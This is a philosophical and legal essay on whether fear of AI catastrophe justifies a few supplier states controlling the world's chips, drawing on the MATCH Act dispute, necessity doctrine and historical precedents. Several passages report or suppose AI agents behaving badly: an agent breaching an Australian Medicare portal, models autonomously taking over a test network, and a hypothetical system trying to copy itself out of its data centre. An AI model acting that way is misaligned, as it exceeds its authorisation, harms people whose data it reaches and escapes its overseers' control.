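# Emergency arguments for letting a few states control the world's AI computing power

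## Who controls AI computing power, and what the emergency argument claims

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Firms in a few countries design and make the most advanced chips, and firms in a slightly different group of countries build the machines and parts that chip factories need. The countries in both groups are supplier states. Nearly everyone else buys or rents compute from them. A country is an affected state if its access to compute depends on rules it never agreed to.

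Some writers hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and that whoever controls compute could prevent it. The emergency argument builds on this view, claiming that a threatened catastrophe permits supplier states to control compute without the consent of affected states. Its defenders can plead necessity, meaning that breaking a rule was the only way to avert a grave and imminent harm. They can invoke what the political philosopher Michael Walzer called a supreme emergency, a danger so close and terrible that it may justify violating even basic moral limits. Or they can appeal to precaution, which means acting against a possible grave harm before anyone has proof that it will happen. All three arguments start from the same facts about the supply chain and rely on much the same premises.

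### Why a few states can control compute

Chips are the easiest input to advanced AI for a government to control. They are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a frontier system needs thousands of them, whereas algorithms and data can be copied at almost no cost. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, builds its plan for monitoring AI around hardware.

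Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and its best-known competitors are American too. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are some way behind. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make most of this memory.

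An earlier stage of the supply chain, lithography, has the fewest suppliers. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the leading suppliers. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Chinese chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's EUV machines and few for its DUV machines, according to Startmag's *ASML, the Netherlands grumble against the United States*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, recounts that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the Dutch government began limiting exports of some DUV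 machines in 2023.

ASML in turn depends on key German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. So no single state controls the whole supply chain, and a state that wants to cut off access to it needs the other states in the chain to cooperate.

### The MATCH Act and the quarrel among suppliers

Not all of the others want to. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced by Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, has been before the US Congress since April 2026. According to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), the act aims to stop adversaries from buying, from the United States or its partners, "chokepoint" chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves.

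The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American agencies 60 days to list the chokepoint equipment. Equipment would qualify if no "country of concern" makes a comparable tool in high volume. Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add some others. Every DUV immersion machine, the more capable kind of DUV tool, would go on the list automatically. Allied supplier states would then have until day 150 to ban sales of the listed equipment to countries of concern and to stop sales and servicing of a much wider range of items at the plants the bill targets. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the agencies would have to issue rules extending American jurisdiction to that ally's exports.

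American export rules would cover any foreign-made item that contains controlled American content or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. A Dutch lithography machine with one such chip would be covered. An ally that adopts matching controls can get the American ones lifted, but if it later weakens its own, American agencies must restore theirs within 60 days. An ally that refuses to adopt matching controls would remain subject to the American ones.

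In written answers to parliament on 15 June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), wrote that each country is responsible for its own legislation and that the Netherlands therefore opposes the bill's extraterritorial effect. The Netherlands judges each licence application on its merits, and a blanket rule of refusal would end that practice. The minister also wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and has set up its own controls. The dispute is therefore about who decides on the controls and how far they should go.

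By late autumn European officials were objecting more bluntly to the US bill. Sjoerdsma told members of parliament in a debate on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both facts come from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state agency Xinhua summarises reporting by POLITICO. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026).

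The bill may pass despite this. Supporters have attached it to the annual defence budget, with a vote due in mid-December, and Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) puts its chance of defeat at close to nil while it remains attached. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico.

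The Dutch objection is partly about money. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. These figures come from *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on ASML's annual report and on Reuters. The MATCH Act would also affect repairs and software updates for machines already in Chinese factories. The Dutch complaint is still sound, because the Netherlands, a supplier state by any definition, would become an affected state as well under the act.

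American lawmakers have not made the emergency argument. The findings that open the House draft concern the military balance and the American lead in chips, and do not mention an AI catastrophe. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) presented the bill as part of an effort to keep America ahead in an "AI Arms Race". However, someone who did accept the emergency argument would want to use the mechanisms Congress has drafted.

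### Who argues for control by a few

Dario Amodei comes closest to supporting such a system because of AI's dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed a global coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and work together to deny them to adversaries. He called the MATCH Act and a companion bill "a good first step".

The argument is based mainly on military power. Amodei expects AI systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps within a year or two, and thinks that a nation even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing a modern army. He also thinks an autocracy with such systems could permanently repress its own people. He concludes that democracies must lead and must make it steadily less attractive for other countries to stay outside their coalition. Amodei adds that every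 nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs" and that ideally the whole world would join. But outsiders would keep that authority only in a limited sense, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can still set its own AI policy but loses most of what that policy would govern.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable AI models in the world. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and the essay credits these controls with much of the American lead. Free trade in chips within a coalition would help secure Anthropic's own supply. The proposal would therefore benefit Anthropic even if the danger turned out to be much smaller than the essay claims, though this does not refute the argument.

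Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about extinction from AI, want nearly the opposite. They fear artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, which nobody knows how to make safe. They propose a halt, led jointly by the United States and China, that could last decades. The plan would ban training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave training below 10^22 unrestricted. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

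An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its two initial members. Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement because they think decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and because the agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties must agree to a change. They expect most other states to sign up once they understand the risk. For those that don't, the plan starts with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by economic sanctions, and allows countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project.

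An earlier proposal focused on domestic control of AI. In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urged the American president to declare a national emergency over AI. The president would place nonvoting, government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies, with the right to read every internal document on AI development. The order would lapse after a year unless renewed. The article justified this by citing a 5 percent chance of extermination, a figure taken from *The Economist*, and arguing that many people would refuse to cross a road at those odds. If the Supreme Court struck the order down, the president could "in a true emergency" ignore the ruling, as Abraham Lincoln defied the chief justice in 1861. The article concedes that the United States cannot control AI alone and expresses hope that the European Union would follow.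 It does not address what to do if others do not follow, which is the question the emergency argument starts with.

The Amodei and Scher proposals both start from catastrophic danger and end with a few states controlling compute, but they give China opposite roles. China is the main state to be kept away from the chips in Amodei's proposal, while in Scher's it sits on the council that decides who may have them. An emergency may show that somebody should take control, but it does not by itself determine who should.

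### The argument, premise by premise

Neither proposal comes with its premises laid out, so it is worth laying them out.

1. If nobody controls access to advanced compute, there is a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Control over compute would cut that risk substantially.
3. Only supplier states can impose such control in time.
4. Supplier states cannot obtain the consent of affected states in time.
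5. Averting the catastrophe outweighs the wrong of acting without consent.

Therefore supplier states may control compute without the consent of affected states.

Evidence for premise 1 accumulated in late 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. Both models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. A well-defended target might have held, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026), an evaluator of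 AI systems, measured how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that models complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, is now up to 27 hours, and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some agents have already misbehaved outside the laboratory. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune (October 2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Australia's government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age (November 2026), *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

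These findings make the danger hard to dismiss, but they do not establish the probability of catastrophe, for which defenders of the argument still rely on opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, supposing that AI comes to outperform people at everything. Every incident on OpenAI's list, and both models in the British test, came from an American company with lawful access to its chips. Yet people who speak of "uncontrolled compute" usually mean compute that someone else controls. The best available evidence gives premise 1 little support if the term is used that way. If the premise covers all compute, it supports controls on American developers at least as strongly as controls on Chinese ones.

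Premise 2 holds only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 operations today would take about a hundredth of that in a little over four years. It would then fall below their lower limit, where nobody monitors training. Controlling chips without restricting research would therefore work for only some years, which is why their agreement also bans research into better algorithms.

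Export controls may also speed up China's efforts to build its own chipmaking tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that cutting off sales would have this effect, as Stanciuc reports. His company profits from those sales, but the logic is sound. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House committee, disagrees mainly about timing. He said that without these tools, China likely won't be able to make its own chips "for years to come". Both could be right, because controls might work well for some years but leave behind a rival supply chain that no current supplier state can restrict.

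Only those who make the chips can withhold them, but premise 3 also depends on the supplier states acting together. They do so only if they agree, and in December 2026 they did not. If the Netherlands refuses to go along, the premise would have to be narrowed to something like "only the United States can impose control in time, by coercing other supplier states". This is a different claim, and it adds a second set of governments that have not consented, the coerced supplier states.

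The weighing in premise 5 remains, and it requires first identifying the wrong to be weighed. On most views, a state does not need a buyer's permission to decline to sell its own goods. If American law forbids American firms to sell chips to Nigeria, Nigeria loses a purchase, but whether it is wronged is arguable. It may be if it has no other seller and comes to depend on the chips for its hospitals and economy, or if Washington had promised to trade. The wrong is much clearer when the United States tells a Dutch firm what it may sell to a Chinese one, or when a council of two powers sends inspectors to a third country and sanctions it for training a model. Forbidding others to sell is more serious than refusing to sell, and forbidding others to build is more serious still, so an emergency that justifies refusing to sell may fall well short of justifying the other two.

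### Excuse, permission and authority

The word "may" in the conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could refer to an excuse, a permission or authority. Suppose a farmer opens a neighbour's sluice gate at night because she believes the river is about to flood the village. She has an excuse if she should not have opened it (she misread the river, or could have woken the neighbour) but we don't blame her, given what she knew. She has a permission if she was right to open it, even if she owes the neighbour something for the flooded field. She has authority if, from now on, she gets to decide when any gate on the river opens and the other farmers must obey her.

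What affected states may do, and what they owe, depends on which of these the supplier states have. If supplier states have only an excuse, their controls wrong affected states, which can demand redress and are entitled to look for ways around them. If they have a permission, they do no wrong by imposing controls, but no one else has a duty to help, and China remains free to develop its own lithography machines. Authority would create such a duty, so a Dutch government that let ASML keep servicing machines in China would be violating an obligation, not just defying a stronger country.

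None of the five premises includes a duty to obey, so at best they establish a permission. The actual proposals go further. The House draft would "establish U.S. jurisdiction" over other countries' exports, and jurisdiction is a claim to be obeyed. An Executive Council that sets training limits for states with no seat on it makes the same claim. Amodei's coalition needs only a permission to withhold its own chips from outsiders, because doing so requires nobody's obedience. But if a member such as the Netherlands wants to sell, the coalition needs that member to have a duty to obey.

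Someone who claims that the supplier states have authority has to add a premise. The natural one is a version of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's test for legitimate authority, that affected states would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the supplier states' directives than by each judging for itself. That claim isn't absurd when a danger crosses borders and few governments have the staff to assess it, but it depends on the supplier states being good judges of the danger. Donald Trump, the president of the most important supplier state, has dismissed concerns over AI risks as a "hoax", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. His government can't reasonably ask other states to defer to its judgment of how serious the threat is while he denies that the threat exists.

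### Could anyone get consent in time?

Affected states could speak for themselves in September 2026, at the United Nations General Assembly and at a Security Council meeting on AI the same week. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised the subject, compared with five delegations four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the statements of governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

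They disagreed. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the plainest demand for consent, saying that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said he took the danger seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, objected to the emphasis on risk: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals.

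Nigeria's government doubts premise 1. Pakistan's accepts much of it but distrusts the people who would act on it. Barbados asked for an opportunity to shape the rules, which is less than a veto. India's position is the hardest to reconcile with any outside control of compute, because a right to build one's own models is little use without the chips to train them. These passages come from speeches, and no government accepts or rejects a particular scheme in them. But they do suggest that a supplier state seeking consent would meet several different objections, only some of which it could answer by giving other governments a say in the rules.

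Premise 4 is nearly certain to be true in its strongest form, where consent means every government's consent. The United Nations has 193 members. Even if each independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing to a control regime, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99^193, or about 14 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about one in 20,000. Governments do not decide independently, and Scher and colleagues count on American and Chinese influence to bring nearly all of them in. But under a unanimity rule any one government can block the regime, and holding out becomes more valuable as others sign, because the last country outside a halt on AI could develop it without competitors or demand a lot in return for signing.

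Holdouts matter more here than in most treaties because one may be enough to cause the harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. If they are right, a state that refuses to join forgoes a benefit and also keeps everyone else exposed to the harm. Few people think sovereignty gives a government the right to expose others in this way.

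The pace of the technology also supports premise 4. Going by the MATCH Act, a supplier state might wait 150 days for others to agree, or 240 with the extension. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the tasks that AI systems can complete would become about two and a half times as long in 150 days and about four and a half times as long in 240. The next session of the UN's dialogue on AI governance is in May 2027.

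The holdout problem is real, and it makes waiting for every state hopeless, but it does not show that control must fall to two states, or to one. The options between 193 states and two include a vote by a large majority, an agreement among the states with any prospect of building dangerous systems, and a council on which affected states elect some of the members. In September Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and for exploring an international institution. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported it at the launch. Their support is not consent to compute controls, but it suggests that not all states would refuse to cooperate. A supplier state that relies on premise 4 ought to show that these middle routes would also take too long, and the proposals for control by a few do not attempt this in any detail.

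It is also unclear that time runs out when the premise supposes. The MATCH Act's sponsors introduced it on 2 April, and Congress had still not passed it in early December. That is about eight months, as long as the longest period the bill would give an ally to agree. A government that takes eight months to decide cannot easily claim that it had no time to ask for consent. When Washington has asked, it has sometimes got a positive response. The Netherlands adopted its 2023 limits on DUV machines under its own law, and Šefčovič, while rejecting the bill, offered closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing". Europeans have consented to a good deal of control but not to all that Washington wants, and failing to get consent to that much is different from running out of time to get it.

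If it is wrong to impose a serious burden on people without their consent, developers in supplier states are already doing wrong with their governments' permission, a point the premise's defenders seldom mention. American companies are building systems that, by the estimates of some of the people who build them, might kill everyone on Earth, and nobody asked Barbados whether they should. Nor did anyone ask Australians whether they would accept the risk of an AI agent in their health records.

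A defender of the emergency argument can argue that affected states will live either under controls they did not agree to or under risks they did not agree to, and that the controls are better. On this view, the wrong in premise 5 is less serious than it looked, because it has to be weighed against another wrong of the same kind. This seems to me a fair but limited point.

This argument supports less than the defender needs, though. If the complaint is that developers in supplier states expose the world to danger without asking, the obvious remedy is for those states to restrain them, which requires no foreign government's consent. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months, so restraint at home may not be enough, and control abroad might eventually have to follow. But supplier states should restrain their own companies first. A state that lets its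 companies push ahead and then cites the resulting danger to ration everyone else's chips is asking others to bear a risk that it chose to run.

It is also unclear whose consent is at stake. States consent through governments, which do not always represent the people who would live with the result. A ruler may reject compute controls because AI is useful for watching the population, which is one of Amodei's worries, and it would be odd to treat that refusal as the population's own. Similarly, if China signed an agreement with the United States, it would bind more than a billion people who had no vote on it.

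This weakens the objection from consent somewhat. If a government's refusal is poor evidence of what its people want, overriding it may wrong them less than it seems to, and some of them might be grateful. But this does much less to justify control by the supplier states. Doubts about whether Nigeria's government speaks for Nigerians give the American government no standing to speak for them, and Nigerians can at least vote their own government out. Elected governments such as those of Barbados, India and the Netherlands are also asking for a say, so a defender cannot dismiss the demand as the self-interest of autocrats. And the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose prime minister linked AI infrastructure to the country's cobalt at the General Assembly, might reasonably ask why controlling a different scarce input should give other states a share in ruling when controlling cobalt does not.

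## Necessity: breaking a rule as the only way to prevent disaster

A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard comes across a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who invented this case, concludes that she may do all of this, and it is hard to disagree. But *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg 1977) adds that she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

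Feinberg uses a distinction from another philosopher, Judith Thomson, to explain how someone who has done nothing wrong can still owe a debt. A person infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it only if she also acts wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg rejects the alternative view that property rights, fully spelled out, contain an exception for blizzards, which would mean the hiker infringed no right. He argues that her payment would then be charity, whereas almost everyone thinks of it as a debt. If he is right, a supplier state with a good plea of necessity may override an affected state's rights but must pay for the damage.

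Feinberg's hiker has to leave the cabin when the storm passes, and she may not change the locks or decide who shelters there next winter. Feinberg does not discuss this, presumably because nobody would think otherwise. Even during the storm, she has no authority over the owner. If he were at home, he would have to let her in whether or not she ordered him to, as he would anyone freezing on his doorstep. Necessity covers particular acts while the danger lasts, but even a perfect plea of necessity does not oblige anyone to obey the person making it.

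An important difference between the cabin and compute is that the cabin's owner was in no danger. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, includes this feature in the legal plea, which he describes as breaching a duty owed to a "less imperilled State". But an AI catastrophe would threaten Barbados as much as the United States. A closer comparison might be an avalanche heading for both the hiker's tent and the owner's cabin, when the only explosives that could divert it are in the owner's shed. Taking them is easier to justify than burning the furniture, since it may save the owner too. But if the owner is there and has a different plan, the danger to the hiker's life doesn't give her the right to overrule him, because his life is also in danger.

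### Is refusing to sell a wrong?

Only someone who breaks a rule needs to plead necessity, so it matters which compute controls break one. On one view, a refusal to sell chips does not. Feinberg distinguishes a liberty from a claim-right. A liberty to buy advanced chips means only that Nigeria does no wrong by buying them. If Nigeria has a claim-right, someone else has a duty to supply the chips, or at least not to interfere. Nigeria plainly has the liberty, but it is much harder to say why the United States should have a duty to supply Nigeria, and without such a duty an American refusal wrongs nobody.

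This view is right about some cases, but the American government doesn't own Nvidia's chips. When it bans a sale, it is interfering with a willing seller and a willing buyer, not just refusing to trade. A buyer with a signed contract loses something it was owed, and the buyer's government may also have a complaint under trade agreements, despite their exceptions for national security.

Feinberg's account also helps explain why a buyer's dependence matters. On his view, the right to life includes a claim to rescue from anyone who can provide it without danger to themselves, so cutting off the only compute that a country's hospitals can rent may breach a duty. It also matters whether sellers refuse separately or together. A shopkeeper may turn a customer away, but that doesn't justify every shop in the valley agreeing to do the same and punishing any shop that breaks the agreement.

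A state that refuses to sell its new chips to a buyer who has other suppliers, and no contract or treaty right to the chips, probably wrongs no one and doesn't need an emergency to justify it. The other controls are harder to defend. Once a Malaysian company has bought a chip, an American rule about resale governs foreign property in a foreign country. An American cloud company that turns away a foreign customer is declining to sell a service, but an American rule about which customers may log in to a Malaysian data centre from abroad is an attempt to govern Malaysia's market. American control over a Dutch lithography machine has the weakest basis, since the American contribution may be one component that ASML has already paid for.

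A seller can avoid part of this by having the buyer agree to limits on resale and remote use in the contract. But a company cannot agree on behalf of its government. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, holds that a state's consent must be freely given and actually expressed, so it isn't enough that the state would have agreed if asked. Nor does one state's consent excuse a wrong to another. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect every large data centre in the world, their agreement would not change their obligations to India.

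### The conditions in international law

The Commission set out the legal plea of necessity in Article 25 of its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already held that nearly identical conditions in an earlier draft were customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A state that pleads necessity must prove that it meets every condition, and it is not the sole judge of whether it does. The Commission made the plea narrow because states have abused it. Its classic example is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by saying that necessity knows no law.

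The rule-breaking act must protect an essential interest. What counts as essential depends on the circumstances, and it can be an interest of the whole international community. Human survival is as clear a case as any. An American lead in chips, which the MATCH Act's sponsors talk about, is a much less obvious one.

A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. The state has to establish the peril objectively, and fear of a possible event is not enough. The Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future and disagreement among informed experts, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

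Breaking the rule must also be the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if there is any lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include working with other states or through international organisations. The plea does not cover anything beyond what is strictly necessary.

The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it breaches, or of the international community. The acting state must judge this by reasonably assessing the interests on every side, not just its own priorities.

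Finally, the state must not have contributed to the situation. The Commission counts only substantial contributions, not "incidental or peripheral" ones.

Under Article 26, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and torture. The Commission also leaves the lawfulness of military intervention to other rules. A government that wanted to bomb a foreign data centre would therefore need a justification other than necessity.

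Under Article 27, a state must comply with its duty again as soon as the necessity ends, and must comply in part if the danger lessens. The article also leaves open a claim for compensation for material loss. The Commission did not say when a state must pay, so the duty to compensate is less certain in law than in Feinberg's ethics, where the hiker owes a debt. But it did explain that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent third state.

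Lawyers have not fully settled whether a plea of necessity gives a state an excuse or a permission. The International Law Commission uses the phrase "precluding wrongfulness", which sounds like a permission, but compares the plea to "defences or excuses" in domestic law. The plea does not give the state authority over anyone under either reading.

### Seals, a tanker and two dams

Early in 1893, Russia banned sealing in parts of the North Pacific that belonged to no state because it feared that unrestricted hunting would exterminate the fur seals. The season was about to open, and most of the ships Russia wanted to keep out were British. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the junior foreign minister Sir Edward Grey told the House of Commons in March that Russia accepted the usual rules on territorial waters. He said it had proposed "special and provisional measures", which the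 two governments were discussing.

In an April letter, preserved as the Office of the Historian's *Note of the Russian Minister of Foreign Affairs to Sir Robert Morier*, the Russian foreign minister wrote that Russia wanted only the minimum needed to keep the seals from dying out before negotiations could start. At Britain's request, Russia would limit the killing on its own islands that year to 30,000 seals, down from an average of 50,000 under its contract with a sealing company, and would let a British agent visit the islands. It would not hand captured ships to the nearest British authority, because its patrols might then spend the season sailing 3,000 miles to Victoria, in Canada. By June the British government was presenting papers to Parliament on an "Agreement" for the year. In 1911 Russia, Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to a lasting ban on sealing at sea, in a treaty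 whose first article appears in The New Zealand Gazette's *Fur Seal Convention Text*.

No court ruled on the Russian measures, so they show what another government would tolerate, not what the law allowed. They are still about the most favourable precedent a supplier state could cite. Russia acted alone at first, but it did so for one season, in limited zones and while offering to negotiate, and it also restrained its own hunters.

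In March 1967, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Ten days later, after attempts to contain the oil had failed, British forces bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of everything else it had tried. No government protested.

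The Commission's description of the operation as successful is too favourable. Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, recounts that about a quarter of the bombs missed, high tides put out the flames on the first day, and nearly all the oil had leaked before the bombing began. The slick fouled 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy. Rares also notes that British Petroleum, which the British government partly owned, had chartered the ship. Britain was therefore connected to the voyage, but probably only incidentally, since the captain's navigation put the tanker on the rocks.

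Governments then agreed on rules for future wrecks in the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), which lets a coastal state act against a damaged ship that threatens its coast with grave and imminent oil pollution. The coastal state must first consult the state where the ship is registered, except in extreme urgency, and must stop once it has averted the danger. If it does more than was reasonably necessary, it must pay for the resulting damage, and either side can take a dispute to conciliation and then arbitration. Every coastal state that joins has the same right, but the right applies only after an accident to a particular ship and doesn't give anyone the power to decide who may run tankers.

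In 1995 Canadian officials seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas, even though a regional organisation already managed the fishery. Canada argued that overfishing threatened the halibut and that the organisation's rules were not working. Canada released the ship and agreed to repeal its regulations as they applied to Spanish and Portuguese vessels. The International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether acting alone can count as the "only" way to prevent harm when the responsible institution is ineffective. A supplier state that acted alone because it considered the United Nations ineffective would face the same question.

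The fullest judicial test concerned a linked system of dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped work, fearing damage to groundwater, wildlife and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests but ruled against Hungary on nearly everything else. The dangers were mostly long-term and uncertain. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the dam at Gabčíkovo was finished. Hungary could also have tipped gravel into the river to replace what eroded, or treated river water for Budapest, and it did not matter that treatment would cost more.

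The Court also found that Hungary had helped cause the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, then stopped work three months later. Even a successful plea of necessity would not have shown that Hungary had complied with the treaty or that the treaty no longer bound it. The plea would have spared Hungary legal responsibility, but Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation.

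### Stopping one training run, or licensing them all

Suppose a company abroad is three weeks from finishing a large training run. A whistleblower has passed on test results showing that the half-trained system can break into well-defended networks and has tried to copy itself out of the data centre. The company won't stop, and its government won't look at the evidence. A supplier state can switch off the chips remotely, but doing so would breach its duty not to interfere in another country.

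This plea has a real chance of succeeding because the interest is essential and the date is close. The evidence concerns this system specifically, unlike a survey about AI in general, although a court would still want to know how an escape would lead to mass deaths. The supplier state must show that it sought action from the company, the government and any other body that could have acted in time. If pausing the run for a month would be enough, the state is not allowed to wreck the chips. The company loses time and money, but a court can estimate the loss and the supplier state can compensate for it. If the same machines also served the country's hospitals, shutting them all down might impair an essential interest, and the plea would probably fail. Once the run is safe or has ended, the supplier state is again fully bound by its duty not to interfere.

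Suppose instead that the supplier states announce that nobody may train a large model without a licence from them. The interest is the same, but the rule does not target a particular training run. A defender could cite the Danube case, where the Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already "certain and inevitable". If Scher and colleagues could establish that superintelligence will arrive and end in catastrophe unless someone intervenes, it would not matter that the date was years away. At present they can't establish this, and a 10 percent chance is far from inevitable.

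The Court's standard may be too strict ethically. The hiker can break the window without being certain that she would otherwise freeze, and a one-in-ten chance of everyone's death is a grave peril by any ordinary standard. But breaking a window does little damage, whereas a licensing system would restrict many harmless projects, and the plea covers only what is strictly necessary. Affected states could need foreign permission for their most ambitious AI work for as long as the system lasted. Compensation would be close to guesswork, because much of the loss would be things that nobody got to build. It is also hard to say when the supplier states' duties would resume, because the halt Scher and colleagues propose could last decades.

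A defender might object that the first case is unrepresentative because it includes a whistleblower, which most dangerous runs won't have. A state has to find a dangerous run before it can stop it. So if it is allowed to stop such runs, perhaps it is also allowed to do what is needed to find them, which means permanent monitoring.

This is a serious reply, and it supports finding out where the large clusters of chips are and what they are used for. It gives much less support to a power to refuse permission for runs that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Because monitoring has to continue for years, there is also time to ask other states to agree to it. Governments dealt with shipwrecks, which also recur, by treaty. According to IMO, the UN's shipping agency, that treaty didn't enter into force until 1975, eight years after the wreck, which would be far too slow for AI. So a supplier state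 might reasonably plead necessity for temporary monitoring while it negotiates a permanent system, as Russia did for one sealing season. If it isn't negotiating, it is using an emergency to justify a permanent arrangement.

### The supplier states' share in the danger

A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, and this rule threatens even the strongest case. The United States hosts the companies with the most capable models. Their being private doesn't exempt it, because the US government could restrain them and a state can contribute "by act or omission", in the Court's words. Hungary lost on this ground because it agreed to a dam and then changed its mind about the timetable. Letting one's own companies lead the race to build the dangerous technology looks like a larger contribution.

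Other supplier states are less involved, but the Netherlands gets its leverage from the machines that made the most advanced chips possible. The states that can best claim to have contributed nothing, such as Barbados, have no chips to withhold.

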